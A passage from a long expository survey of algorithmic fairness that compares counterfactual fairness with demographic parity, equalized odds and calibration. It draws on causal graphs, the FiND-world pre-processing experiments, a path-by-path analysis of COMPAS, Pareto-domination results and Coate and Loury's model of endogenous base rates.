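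Real data may contain several biases at once. Suppose that race and past behaviour both affect who enters a court's records, and race also affects which new offences police detect. By Anthis and Veitch's rules for reading graphs, none of the three criteria then matches counterfactual fairness. Selection links race to the features that race does not affect, by a path that does not pass through the label. This path rules out demographic parity and equalized odds, and the direct effect of race on the label rules out calibration. The graph determines which criterion fits only when one kind of bias accounts for the whole difference.

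All three graphs also imply that the true base rates would be equal in a population without the bias. They are versions of Friedler and colleagues' axiom "we're all equal", each with a different explanation for the gap in the data. The criteria agree in the unbiased population, as expected, since equal base rates are a known exception to the impossibility theorems. The new result is that one criterion remains informative in the biased data, and that the type of bias determines which one.

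### When group membership has real effects

The theorem on accuracy and the method for building the fair predictor both require the association between group and label to be *purely spurious*. Formally, this means that among people in the same group with the same unaffected features, the other features provide no further information about the label. Anthis and Veitch also say it means that changing a person's group would not change their label, but this description does not fit their measurement-error graph, where group affects the recorded label.

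The formal condition excludes cases in which group affects a feature that affects the outcome, such as group → employment → repayment. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version in which a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified applicant, who is then more likely to default on a loan. A counterfactually fair lender would have to give her the same score as an equally qualified person who got the job. But her higher risk of default is real, so ignoring it makes the lender's predictions less accurate, even with perfect data.

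Although he helped devise the standard, Silva (2024) takes this problem seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He asks whether a loan helps such applicants if they may end up struggling with debt. He answers that society could share more of the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, so that it doesn't fall mostly on the applicant.

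A real effect that bypasses the recorded features can satisfy the formal condition. Suppose customers avoid a shop because of its owner's ethnicity, and the owner therefore defaults:

unaffected features → repayment ← group

This graph implies the same independences as the graph for measurement error, so the matching criterion is again demographic parity. Two people could agree on that and still disagree about whether the group's lower repayment rate is a recording error or an actual loss to the bank. They can use the graph to work out which criterion goes with counterfactual fairness, but not to decide whether a lender ought to be counterfactually fair.

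The condition can also fail when group has no effect on the true outcome. For example, if race affects policing but not offending, a defendant's number of prior arrests is still informative, because within each group people with more arrests are more likely to offend again. But the number would have been different under different policing, so it is not an unaffected feature. It reflects both the person's behaviour and police behaviour, and the association is not purely spurious.

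The averaging method used in the experiment then stops working. Suppose a naive model adds 10 percentage points of risk per prior arrest in a heavily policed group and 15 in another group of the same size. The average is 12.5, so someone with three arrests gets a risk of 37.5%. If they would have had only two arrests as a member of the other group, their risk would have been 25%. The method removes the direct influence of group on the score but leaves its influence on the number of arrests. Anthis and Veitch name the "purely spurious" assumption as a limitation. Their example of recidivism prediction includes past convictions, which raise the same difficulty.

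### Does parity guarantee counterfactual fairness?

The claimed equivalence between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity requires faithfulness in only one direction. In the measurement-error graph, a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity, so a difference between groups in the share of people flagged is enough to show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair. The converse, that a predictor satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair, requires faithfulness. A designer who sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize approval rates deliberately violates faithfulness, as in the counterexample to Saravanakumar's derivation.

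Such a designer may or may not achieve counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of the applicants to a college from group A score 80 on a test and half score 60, while in group B half score 70 and half score 50. The college admits people from group A who score at least 75 and people from group B who score at least 65. It therefore admits half of each group. Whether it treats individuals fairly depends on the scores they would have had in the other group:

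| | Score as a member of A | Score as a member of B | Admitted as A | Admitted as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect on everyone, first half | 80 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Same effect on everyone, second half | 60 | 50 | No | No |
| Different effects, first half | 80 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Different effects, second half | 60 | 70 | No | Yes |

If membership of group B lowers everyone's score by 10 points, the cut-offs cancel its effect exactly and the rule is counterfactually fair. If it lowers some people's scores by 30 points and raises others' by 10, every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. The college sees the same scores in both cases. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not distinguish the two cases, because researchers would observe only one of each person's two scores.

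Silva proves a more general version using a predictor that measures how far a person's score is above or below their group's average. This predictor satisfies demographic parity, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how strongly people's scores correlate with the scores they would have had in the other group. Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under a strong assumption about how these scores are related, such as that group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

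He was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, in which Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two standards are nearly equivalent. They first prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that background variables are independent of group. For the other direction, they start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the background variable. A second predictor that repeats this output is unaffected by changing group, so it is counterfactually fair in the model they constructed.

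They call this modification trivial, and Silva objects that it proves nothing about the real causes of people's features. In the example above, the college could declare that its admission decisions measure applicants' underlying talent. If group affected people's scores differently, everyone would still have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

The first direction is correct when its assumption holds. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of graduate admissions in which group and the other variables share no hidden causes. Selection, however, makes background variables and group associated in the data, and Silva points out that counterfactual fairness then need not imply demographic parity. In the lab-test example, for instance, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

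Rosenblatt and Witter also ran two of Kusner and colleagues' methods on data from American law schools. Both methods were counterfactually fair according to their own causal models. One method's predictions had similar distributions across groups defined by race and sex, but the other's clearly differed. Silva attributes such differences to causal models that do not fit the data. If so, checking demographic parity is a useful test of a causal model that implies it, and a failure shows that some part of the model is wrong.

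Based on their result, Anthis and Veitch suggest achieving counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, which adjust a predictor until it meets a chosen criterion. But this adjustment can create the cancellations that faithfulness excludes. Their experiment doesn't address the problem, because they built a counterfactually fair predictor and then measured the group criteria. They never adjusted a predictor to meet a group criterion and then checked whether it was counterfactually fair.

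### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Counterfactual fairness also requires specifying what it would mean for someone to belong to another group. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical black defendant, and ask what his white counterpart would be like. Bob might have been born to white parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They leave the question open, but the answer determines which features count as unaffected by race. For example, a fair predictor may use Bob's neighbourhood only if he would also have lived there had he been white.

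Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem is conceptual. Her concern is not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, since experimenters can easily change the name on a job application. She holds that slavery, segregation and other historical practices created racial categories, and that signs of race shape how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, two people cannot be identical in every relevant way except race. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a degree from Howard University, a historically black institution, which has a different social meaning on a white applicant's CV than on a black applicant's.

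*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at causal graphs, which assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. In one hypothetical graph, being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. If all Catholics began to attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would remain the same category in the graph. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it is not a separate effect of being Catholic.

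Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. A causal analyst might draw the graph sex → department → admission and ask whether sex has any further effect once department is fixed. Kusner and colleagues allow for this with a version of counterfactual fairness that ignores paths judged acceptable, such as one through an applicant's own choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. They argue that how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to the same departments as men is a question about a different society, and they doubt that the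 answer can show whether the university discriminated in this one.

If they are right, the division between affected and unaffected features is hard to maintain, because some supposed effects of group membership are part of the group itself. Defenders of causal models have offered several replies. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make. Mossé and colleagues mention a well-known experiment that changed applicants' names, in which those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

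Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, propose estimating the effect of changing a decision-maker's perception of someone's group at a stated moment. Everything before that moment is treated as unaffected by the change. Using records of American police stops, they estimated that drivers would be arrested 8.2 percentage points less often if police perceived them as white instead of black from the decision to search onwards. The difference was 3.9 points if the perception changed only at the decision to arrest.

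This makes the counterfactual much clearer, but the choice of moment can then determine whether a tool passes. If the change happens when a judge receives a risk score, a defendant's prior arrests are unaffected, and any tool that leaves out race passes. If it happens at birth, it affects almost every feature, leaving few that the tool can use. Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that choosing a later moment means missing earlier discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, a legal category of discrimination, so the definition could affect whether claims succeed in court.

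Mossé and colleagues reply differently, accepting that race consists partly of other attributes. They compare it to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Similarly, they argue, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing some of the attributes that constitute it. The analyst has to state which attributes those are and which changes to them count as a change of race. This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race at all, but people who disagree about what race consists of may still judge the same predictor differently.

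Someone who rejects all these replies can still use part of Anthis and Veitch's result. If a score would meet all three criteria for true outcomes in the whole population, it will still meet demographic parity when outcomes are recorded with errors, and equalized odds when the sample is selected on the label. Those claims concern how police record crimes and how hospitals choose whom to test, so they don't require imagining Bob as white. But without the counterfactual, meeting the remaining criterion is no longer evidence that the score would have treated Bob the same way if he had belonged to another group.

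## If the effects of group membership are removed, do the criteria agree?

Counterfactual fairness concerns how a predictor would treat a person if they belonged to another group, and it leaves the outcomes in the data unchanged. In a related proposal, researchers estimate what the data, including the outcomes, would look like if group membership had no effect on anybody, and then train and test predictors on those data.

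### The FiND world

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are alike in every respect, so a society has to decide which differences matter for each kind of decision. For tax rates, the relevant difference is usually income. For pretrial detention, it may be the type of crime and the probability of reoffending. Someone must also decide which attributes to protect and how treatment should depend on the relevant differences.

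A society that protects an attribute such as ethnicity may take responsibility for its effects. If ethnicity affects schooling, and schooling affects reoffending, society may decide that courts should not hold this effect against defendants. Bothmann and colleagues therefore propose basing decisions on a *fictitious and normatively desired* (FiND) world, in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. For example, a prejudiced employer may have rejected a qualified woman who later applies for a loan. In the FiND world she got the job, so the lender predicts whether she would repay the loan with that salary.

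### Why the criteria can all hold there

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, work out what this world implies for the impossibility theorems. Suppose that group affects an applicant's debts, and that both group and debts affect repayment. To draw the FiND world, we delete every arrow that starts at group:

real world: group → debts → repayment, and group → repayment

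FiND world: debts → repayment, with group unconnected

If nothing else links group to these variables, the same share of each group repays. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the theorems, so the criteria no longer conflict.

However, a predictor can fail to meet the criteria even when base rates are equal and it satisfies demographic parity. Suppose half of each group repays and a bank approves half of each group, but is always right about group A and always wrong about group B. Group is independent of repayment and, separately, of approval, yet the true positive rate is 100% in group A and 0% in group B.

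Excluding such cases requires group to be independent of outcome and prediction jointly, so that even knowing both reveals nothing about a person's group. Leininger and colleagues derive joint independence from separate independence using a rule called *composition*, under which group is independent of a pair of variables if it is independent of each. This rule does not hold for probabilities in general, as the bank example shows, but it does hold for path-blocking in a causal graph. In the FiND graph, no path connects group to any other variable, so group is independent of all the other variables together. A predictor that uses only the FiND features therefore satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds and sufficiency, because once either the outcome or the prediction is known, group gives no further information about the other.

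The argument requires more than the absence of causal effects, because base rates can differ without them. Suppose that 90% of applicants over 40 repay and 70% of younger ones do, whatever their group, and that three quarters of group A but only one quarter of group B are over 40. The base rates are then 85% in group A and 75% in group B, even though group has no effect on repayment. Leininger and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that group shares no causes with the other variables. They acknowledge that hidden common causes or selection into the data would undermine their graphs.

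### Two ways to approximate it

Nobody can collect data from the FiND world, so Leininger and colleagues estimate them with two existing methods. The first, *fairadapt*, builds a "fair twin" for each person in these steps:

1. Choose one group as the baseline and draw a causal graph.
2. Take the first variable that group affects, such as debts, and find the person's rank among similar members of their own group.
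3. Replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in the baseline group.
4. Repeat this for each later variable, using the values already adjusted, until the outcome itself has been adjusted.

For example, if an applicant in group B has more debt than 80% of similar people in that group, fairadapt replaces that debt with the amount that exceeds the debts of 80% of similar people in group A. It estimates the full distribution of values with quantile regression forests, a machine-learning method.

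The second method, *residual-based warping*, also preserves ranks but mainly needs to estimate averages. It predicts each person's value from a model of their own group, then ranks people in that group by the *residual*, the actual value minus the predicted one. Suppose an applicant in group B asks for a loan of $170,000 and the model predicts $150,000. The residual, $20,000, is larger than 80% of those in group B. If the model for group A predicts $200,000 for a similar person, and the residual at the same rank in group A is $30,000, the applicant's adjusted loan is $230,000.

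Both methods assume that people would keep their rank if they changed group. In the previous section's example of college applicants, the same test scores could arise whether group membership affected everyone equally or reversed some people's ranks. Preserving ranks means choosing the first explanation. This choice doesn't change the groups' averages, but it determines which individuals gain.

### The experiments

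Leininger and colleagues first simulated 25 sets of 10,000 credit applications, each in a real-world version and a FiND version. They then used records of 83,808 mortgage applications that black and non-Hispanic white people made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the black applicants.

The table shows agreement between groups, calculated as 1 minus the gap, so 1 means the groups have equal rates. The last column gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In each row, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of data.

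| Data | Demographic parity | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated real world | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulated FiND world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulated, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulated, warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Wisconsin, original | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
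| Wisconsin, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Wisconsin, warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

The adjusted data brought all four measures close to 1, and the AUC hardly changed. Leininger and colleagues conclude that practitioners no longer have to choose between fairness criteria, or between fairness and accuracy.

The criteria agree largely because of how the researchers adjusted the data. Fairadapt raised the recorded approval rate of black applicants from 48.6% to 67.7%, and warping raised it to 67.9%, the same as for white applicants. Both methods also removed most of the differences in loan purpose and debt. The experiment shows that the adjustments work as designed and that an ordinary model then needs no fairness constraint, but not that a predictor could meet all the criteria for the decisions lenders actually made.

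The AUC on adjusted data measures how well a model predicts the adjusted labels. It was also unlikely to change much, because black applicants made up only 5.2% of the sample. Raising their approval rate by 19 percentage points makes a net change to about 1% of all labels, so the overall AUC could stay almost the same even if the model became much worse at predicting black applicants' outcomes.

The researchers also offer a test of whether adjusted data resemble the FiND world. They train models on the original data with increasingly strong penalties for violating demographic parity. As the penalty rises, the AUC falls on the original test data but rises on FiND data and on the adjusted Wisconsin data. But a much cruder adjustment could also pass this test, such as changing randomly chosen refusals of black applicants to approvals until the two groups' approval rates matched. This is because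 models that give both groups similar scores tend to do better on any labels that have been equalized.

The Wisconsin label also records whether a lender approved an application, not whether the applicant repaid a loan. A model with a high AUC on adjusted labels predicts what lenders would have decided if race had had no effect. That could be useful for correcting prejudiced decisions, but it doesn't predict who will repay. Even a model of repayment in the FiND world wouldn't predict actual repayment, because default risk caused by discrimination is still a real risk to the lender.

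Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates by assuming that all differences come from historical discrimination and biased data collection. This is a causal version of the axiom "we're all equal". They mention, but do not test, a version of the FiND world that keeps effects society considers acceptable. If any such effect remains, base rates can differ and the criteria can conflict again.

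### Business necessity

American employment law has a test for deciding which group differences may remain. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) trace it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job, a justification lawyers call *business necessity*.

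Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use the idea to connect demographic parity and predictive parity. They split the gap in average predictions between two groups into three parts:

gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The *direct effect* is how much predictions would change if people's group changed but their other characteristics did not. The *indirect effect* runs through characteristics that group membership affects, such as education. The *spurious effect* comes from characteristics that are associated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age in the lending example above. Demographic parity requires these three effects to add up to zero. (The paper measures the last two in the opposite direction, so its formula subtracts them.) A stricter version, *causal statistical parity*, requires each effect to be zero,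 so they cannot cancel out.

The gap in predictive parity splits differently. Let Y_A be the outcome a person would have as a member of group A, and Ŷ_A the prediction they would receive, with Y_B and Ŷ_B defined likewise. If no characteristic is associated with group without being affected by it, the difference in outcomes between members of B and A who receive the same prediction ŷ is

[P(Y_B | B, ŷ) − P(Y_A | B, ŷ)] + [P(Y_A | Ŷ_B = ŷ) − P(Y_A | Ŷ_A = ŷ)]

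The first bracket is the effect of group membership on the outcome among members of B who receive the prediction ŷ. A designer cannot change how group membership affects outcomes. The second bracket compares people who would receive ŷ as members of B with people who would receive it as members of A, using the outcomes both would have as members of A. The designer influences this difference by deciding who receives which prediction.

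Suppose that membership in group B lowers every pupil's exam score by 10 points. An accurate predictor gives 60 to a pupil from B who would have scored 70 as a member of A. Among pupils with a prediction of 60, the difference in scores between B and A has two parts. The first is −10, the effect of group membership. The second is +10, because the pupils from B would score 10 points higher than those from A if they were all members of A. The two parts cancel, so predictive parity holds. If the designer removes the effect of group and predicts 70 for the pupil from B, the second part becomes zero but the first is still −10. Predictive parity then fails, because pupils from B with a prediction of 70 score 60, while those from A score 70.

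Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a rule for each causal path. If business necessity justifies a path, its effect on predictions must equal its effect on the outcome; otherwise, its effect on predictions must be zero. Justifying no paths leads to demographic parity, justifying all of them leads towards predictive parity, and justifying only some falls between the two.

The second endpoint, predictive parity, needs an accurate predictor as well as matching effects. Suppose group directly affects the outcome, so that the base rates are 50% and 30%. Everyone in the first group gets a score of 0.5, and in the second group a lottery gives half the people 0.5 and the rest 0.1. The average scores differ by 20 percentage points, as the outcome rates do. But among people who score 0.5, 50% of the first group and only 30% of the second have the outcome. The matching rule leads to predictive parity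 if the designer also chooses the most accurate scores that satisfy it.

### COMPAS, path by path

Plečko and Bareinboim apply their rule to the Broward data. They imagine a court that lets a tool reflect differences in age and sex between white and non-white defendants, but not any effect of race, whether direct or through juvenile offences, prior offences or the seriousness of the charge. They compare COMPAS with new arrests and with their own predictor, which uses fairadapt to remove the forbidden effects. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants. The totals follow from the decomposition.

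| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests | −0.08 | 5.06 | 3.17 | 8.15 |
| COMPAS | 6.00 | 7.73 | 3.75 | 17.48 |
| Adjusted predictor | −0.72 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails the imagined court's test on the two forbidden effects, direct and indirect. It passes on the spurious effect, which does not differ significantly from the one in new arrests. The adjusted predictor passes because neither of its forbidden effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

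The authors conclude that COMPAS clearly violates the legal ban on *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their race. The direct effect of 6 points is weaker evidence of this than they suggest. COMPAS does not use race, so the gap must come from inputs that the analysis leaves out, as in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's comparison. A court might accept some of those inputs.

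The indirect effect depends on the labels. If a court allowed the path through prior offences, the rule would require predictions to reproduce that path's whole effect on new arrests, including any bias from police recording one group's offences more fully. COMPAS might fail even if the path were allowed, because the indirect effect on its predictions is larger than the one on new arrests and the two margins of error barely overlap.

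The conflict between the criteria reappeared in an experiment that varied which paths business necessity justified. Removing every effect gave the smallest gap in demographic parity and the largest gap in predictive parity. Allowing both the indirect and the spurious effects did the opposite and made predictions more accurate. The paper describes the two criteria as complementary instead of mutually exclusive. The principles behind them are complementary, since a court can apply one to age and the other to prior arrests, but no predictor in the experiment satisfied both criteria. Much of the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe becomes a disagreement about which paths are acceptable, but the decomposition doesn't cover equalized odds, the criterion behind ProPublica's headline figures.

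### What removing a path costs

Courts also consider what an employer would lose by giving up a practice. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, note that the European Court of Justice has, in some rulings, accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a reason to allow a practice. They therefore measure how much accuracy a predictor loses, and how much the gap between groups shrinks, when they remove each path. Across several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict.

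This is consistent with the Wisconsin results, because Plečko and Bareinboim measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes and Leininger and colleagues measure it against adjusted ones. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the unavoidable loss of accuracy from perfect counterfactual fairness depends mainly on how strongly group and outcome are related. They are unrelated in the FiND world, so fairness doesn't reduce accuracy there.

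Part of the loss of accuracy comes from removing each path separately. In Plečko and Bareinboim's simplest example, a predictor uses group and one variable that group affects, such as income. Removing the direct effect means ignoring group. Removing the indirect effect means also ignoring income, which discards its information about differences between members of the same group. The car insurer in the previous section avoided this loss by subtracting 2 points from the sportiness of group A's cars. But a rule requiring each effect to be zero forbids that adjustment, because it uses group directly to cancel an indirect effect.

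### Policies that are worse on every stated goal

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) identify a more serious problem. They consider a college that can admit a limited number of applicants and wants both more graduates and more students from an under-represented group. People may disagree about how much diversity matters. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if they would all prefer some other policy with the same number of places.

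Suppose the college satisfies a fairness constraint by rejecting 10 applicants from the under-represented group who each have a 90% chance of graduating and admitting 10 others from the same group who each have a 50% chance. Swapping them would add four graduates on average and leave diversity unchanged. Everyone who values graduation should prefer the swap, however much they care about diversity. The college could also give up some of those extra graduates to admit more people from the under-represented group, and so increase both graduation and diversity.

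To avoid such waste, a policy must rank applicants within each group and admit everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. Counterfactual equalized odds requires admission rates to be equal across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The first requirement determines one group's cut-off from the other's, and the number of places then fixes both, so the second requirement can hold only by coincidence.

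Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly dominated. The same is true of principal fairness and of *path-specific fairness*, which forbids group from influencing decisions along chosen causal paths and includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. The theorem has these main conditions:

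- The people judging the policy agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how to weigh one group against another.
- Applicants' values to the college vary continuously, so no large cluster of applicants is tied.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each fairness definition led to fewer graduates and less diversity than some available alternative. Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, requiring the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance across all the test scores the applicant might have had in the other group. Since no chance exceeds 90%, every one of those scores must also carry a 90% chance. If the applicant might have had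 any score, everyone in the other group has a 90% chance. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group does too. Because places are limited, the common chance then falls to the share of applicants the college can admit.

The college does not always have to use a lottery. If it also knows something that group does not affect, such as age in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, it can use that, although it must still ignore test scores. If changing group would shift everyone's score by the same amount, separate cut-offs can satisfy the definition, but they consider such uniform effects unrealistic. *Counterfactual predictive parity*, which requires the same share of rejected applicants in each group to have been capable of graduating, can also avoid domination. But they prove that it cannot do so when chances of graduation follow a standard bell-like family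 of distributions and are lower on average in the under-represented group, which is a common case.

Demographic parity performs better in this setting. A college that admits the best-prepared 30% of each group uses one cut-off per group and wastes no places. If the under-represented group would otherwise receive fewer places, any alternative that produces more graduates reduces diversity.

The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is. In the FiND world, where both groups have the same distribution of ability, a single cut-off satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and produces the most graduates. "Almost every" excludes this case because exact equality is infinitely rare among all mathematically possible distributions. If two real groups are nearly alike, the theorem may still apply, but the better policy may produce only a handful more graduates.

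Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the criticism to criteria that don't use causal models. They say it also applies in spirit when a rule requires only approximate equality, and mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups. They recommend that designers start from the consequences they want, such as a certain balance between diversity and the number of graduates, and choose a policy that achieves them.

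### Whether the stated goals are fair

The theorem does not apply to people who value something other than diversity and the number of graduates. Someone might believe that a college wrongs an applicant by rejecting them because of a score that racism lowered, even if accepting them means one fewer graduate. That person need not prefer the alternative policy.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) accepts that constraining decisions can produce dominated policies, but argues that the goal a policy is meant to achieve may itself be unfair. For example, a hospital might hire the applicants it expects to get the best performance reviews, which combine patients' recovery rates with the opinions of prejudiced colleagues. Everyone who trusts the reviews can then judge a policy to be the best available even though it discriminates.

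Their remedy is to correct the goal and then pursue it without constraints. The designer first chooses *essential features*, which a decision may legitimately depend on even if they are associated with group. For the hospital, one such feature could be the recovery rate of an applicant's patients. A goal is fair, in their sense, if learning a person's group would not help someone who knows the essential features achieve more of it. The reviews fail this test because group helps predict the colleagues' prejudice. They pass once the effect of that prejudice is subtracted.

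This approach can also detect discrimination that causal definitions miss. Suppose an employer wants to maximize the number of satisfied customers and uses applicants' age and gender to guess who will take parental leave. If parental leave is the protected attribute, every hiring rule based on the application counts as counterfactually fair, even one designed to avoid future parents, because the leave comes later and doesn't affect the application. Jørgensen and colleagues would adjust the goal so that hours lost to leave no longer count against anyone.

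They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a mathematics department with places for half of them. The original goal was to maximize the number of graduates. The corrected goal subtracted 0.07 from the value of admitting each majority applicant, on a scale where admitting someone certain to graduate is worth 1. The correction reduced the number of graduates from 25,670 to 25,573 and raised the number of minority students admitted from 11,057 to 13,114. The corrected policy combines expected graduation with a fixed preference for one group, which is the kind of policy Nilforoshan and colleagues favour, and it is not dominated. The size of the preference came from treating the mathematics test score as essential but not the CV score, and Jørgensen and colleagues regard the choice of essential features as partly an ethical judgement.

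## What changes if people respond to the classifier?

The FiND world has equal base rates because researchers adjust the data. Real base rates can also change, because people may act differently if they know that a classifier will be used to assess them. A base rate is *endogenous* if it depends on the classifier in this way. The impossibility theorems do not apply when base rates are equal, so a designer who can influence behaviour may be able to avoid them by making base rates equal.

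This works only if people change the outcome itself. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another would repay a loan, and the bank's tool favours people who have held a credit card for years. Some applicants raise their scores by asking a relative to add them to an old card. They are no more likely to repay, so the base rates are still 60% and 40% and the criteria still conflict. Changing one's features without changing the outcome is called *gaming*. An applicant who pays off other debts, however, may become able to repay the new loan, which raises the group's base rate. Penn and Patty note that most research on strategic responses to classifiers has studied gaming, where the theorems apply as before.

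### Identical groups with different base rates

Economists studied endogenous base rates long before the fairness theorems appeared. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes employers who decide whom to promote to a demanding job. Workers can qualify by paying for training, which costs some people more than others. Employers see each worker's test result and group, but not whether the worker has trained. The two groups, W and B, have the same range of training costs and take the same test.

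Suppose a promotion is worth $8,000 to any worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. Half of trained workers pass the test and half get an unclear result. A quarter of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. An employer loses twice as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it promotes someone with an unclear result only if the chance that the person trained is above two thirds.

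Now suppose employers believe that 60% of group W and 40% of group B train. A member of W with an unclear result then has a 75% chance of having trained, and a member of B has a 57% chance, so employers promote members of W with unclear results and reject members of B with unclear results. For members of W, training raises the chance of promotion from 25% to 100%. That is worth $6,000, so 60% of them train, as employers believed. For members of B, training raises the chance from zero to 50%. That is worth $4,000, so 40% of them train, again as employers believed.

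The labels in this example are accurate and the true base rates differ, so the theorems apply. But the groups were identical until employers judged them. If employers treated unclear results from B as they treat those from W, 60% of each group would train. No employer can achieve this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

A quota that requires equal promotion rates, which is demographic parity, may not help. If group B is a small minority, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to promote more of its members. They promote everyone in B with an unclear result and a third of those who fail:

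| | Group W | Group B, no quota | Group B, quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Share promoted | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Trained workers promoted | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Untrained workers promoted | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Promoted workers who trained | 86% | 100% | 57% |

Under the quota, training raises a B worker's chance of promotion from 50% to 100%. Training is still worth only $4,000, so the share of B workers who train stays at 40%. If promotion were worth $9,000, the quota would lower that share from 45% to about 33%. Coate and Loury also find conditions in which a quota removes the gap, for example when the test gives little information about who has trained.

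They are more confident in paying members of B a bonus for being promoted. With a bonus of $2,500, training is worth $5,250 to members of B even while employers reject unclear results, so 53% of them train. That is enough for employers to start promoting people with unclear results, and the share who train then rises to 79%. When the bonus ends, the share settles at 60%, the same as in group W. The bonus fails only if employers promote nobody from B, because then nobody can earn it.

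### A court that wants to minimise crime

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, ask which fairness criterion would suit an authority that cares only about its effect on behaviour. They imagine a court that sees evidence about each person, knows the person's group, and can set a different standard of proof for each group. Its one aim is to reduce crime. A person commits a crime if

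TPR − FPR ≤ (gain from crime − gain from staying honest) / penalty

The left-hand side is the chance of conviction for a guilty person minus the chance for an innocent one, which is the extra risk from offending. The right-hand side varies from person to person, and its distribution may differ between groups, perhaps because one group has fewer legal ways to earn a living. But the evidence is equally informative about both groups.

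A larger gap between TPR and FPR can only discourage crime, whatever the people in a group are like. The court therefore makes that gap as large as it can in each group. Because evidence relates to guilt in the same way in both groups, the same standard of proof is best for both, and it gives them the same error rates. The court's decisions then satisfy equalized odds, even though fairness was not one of its aims.

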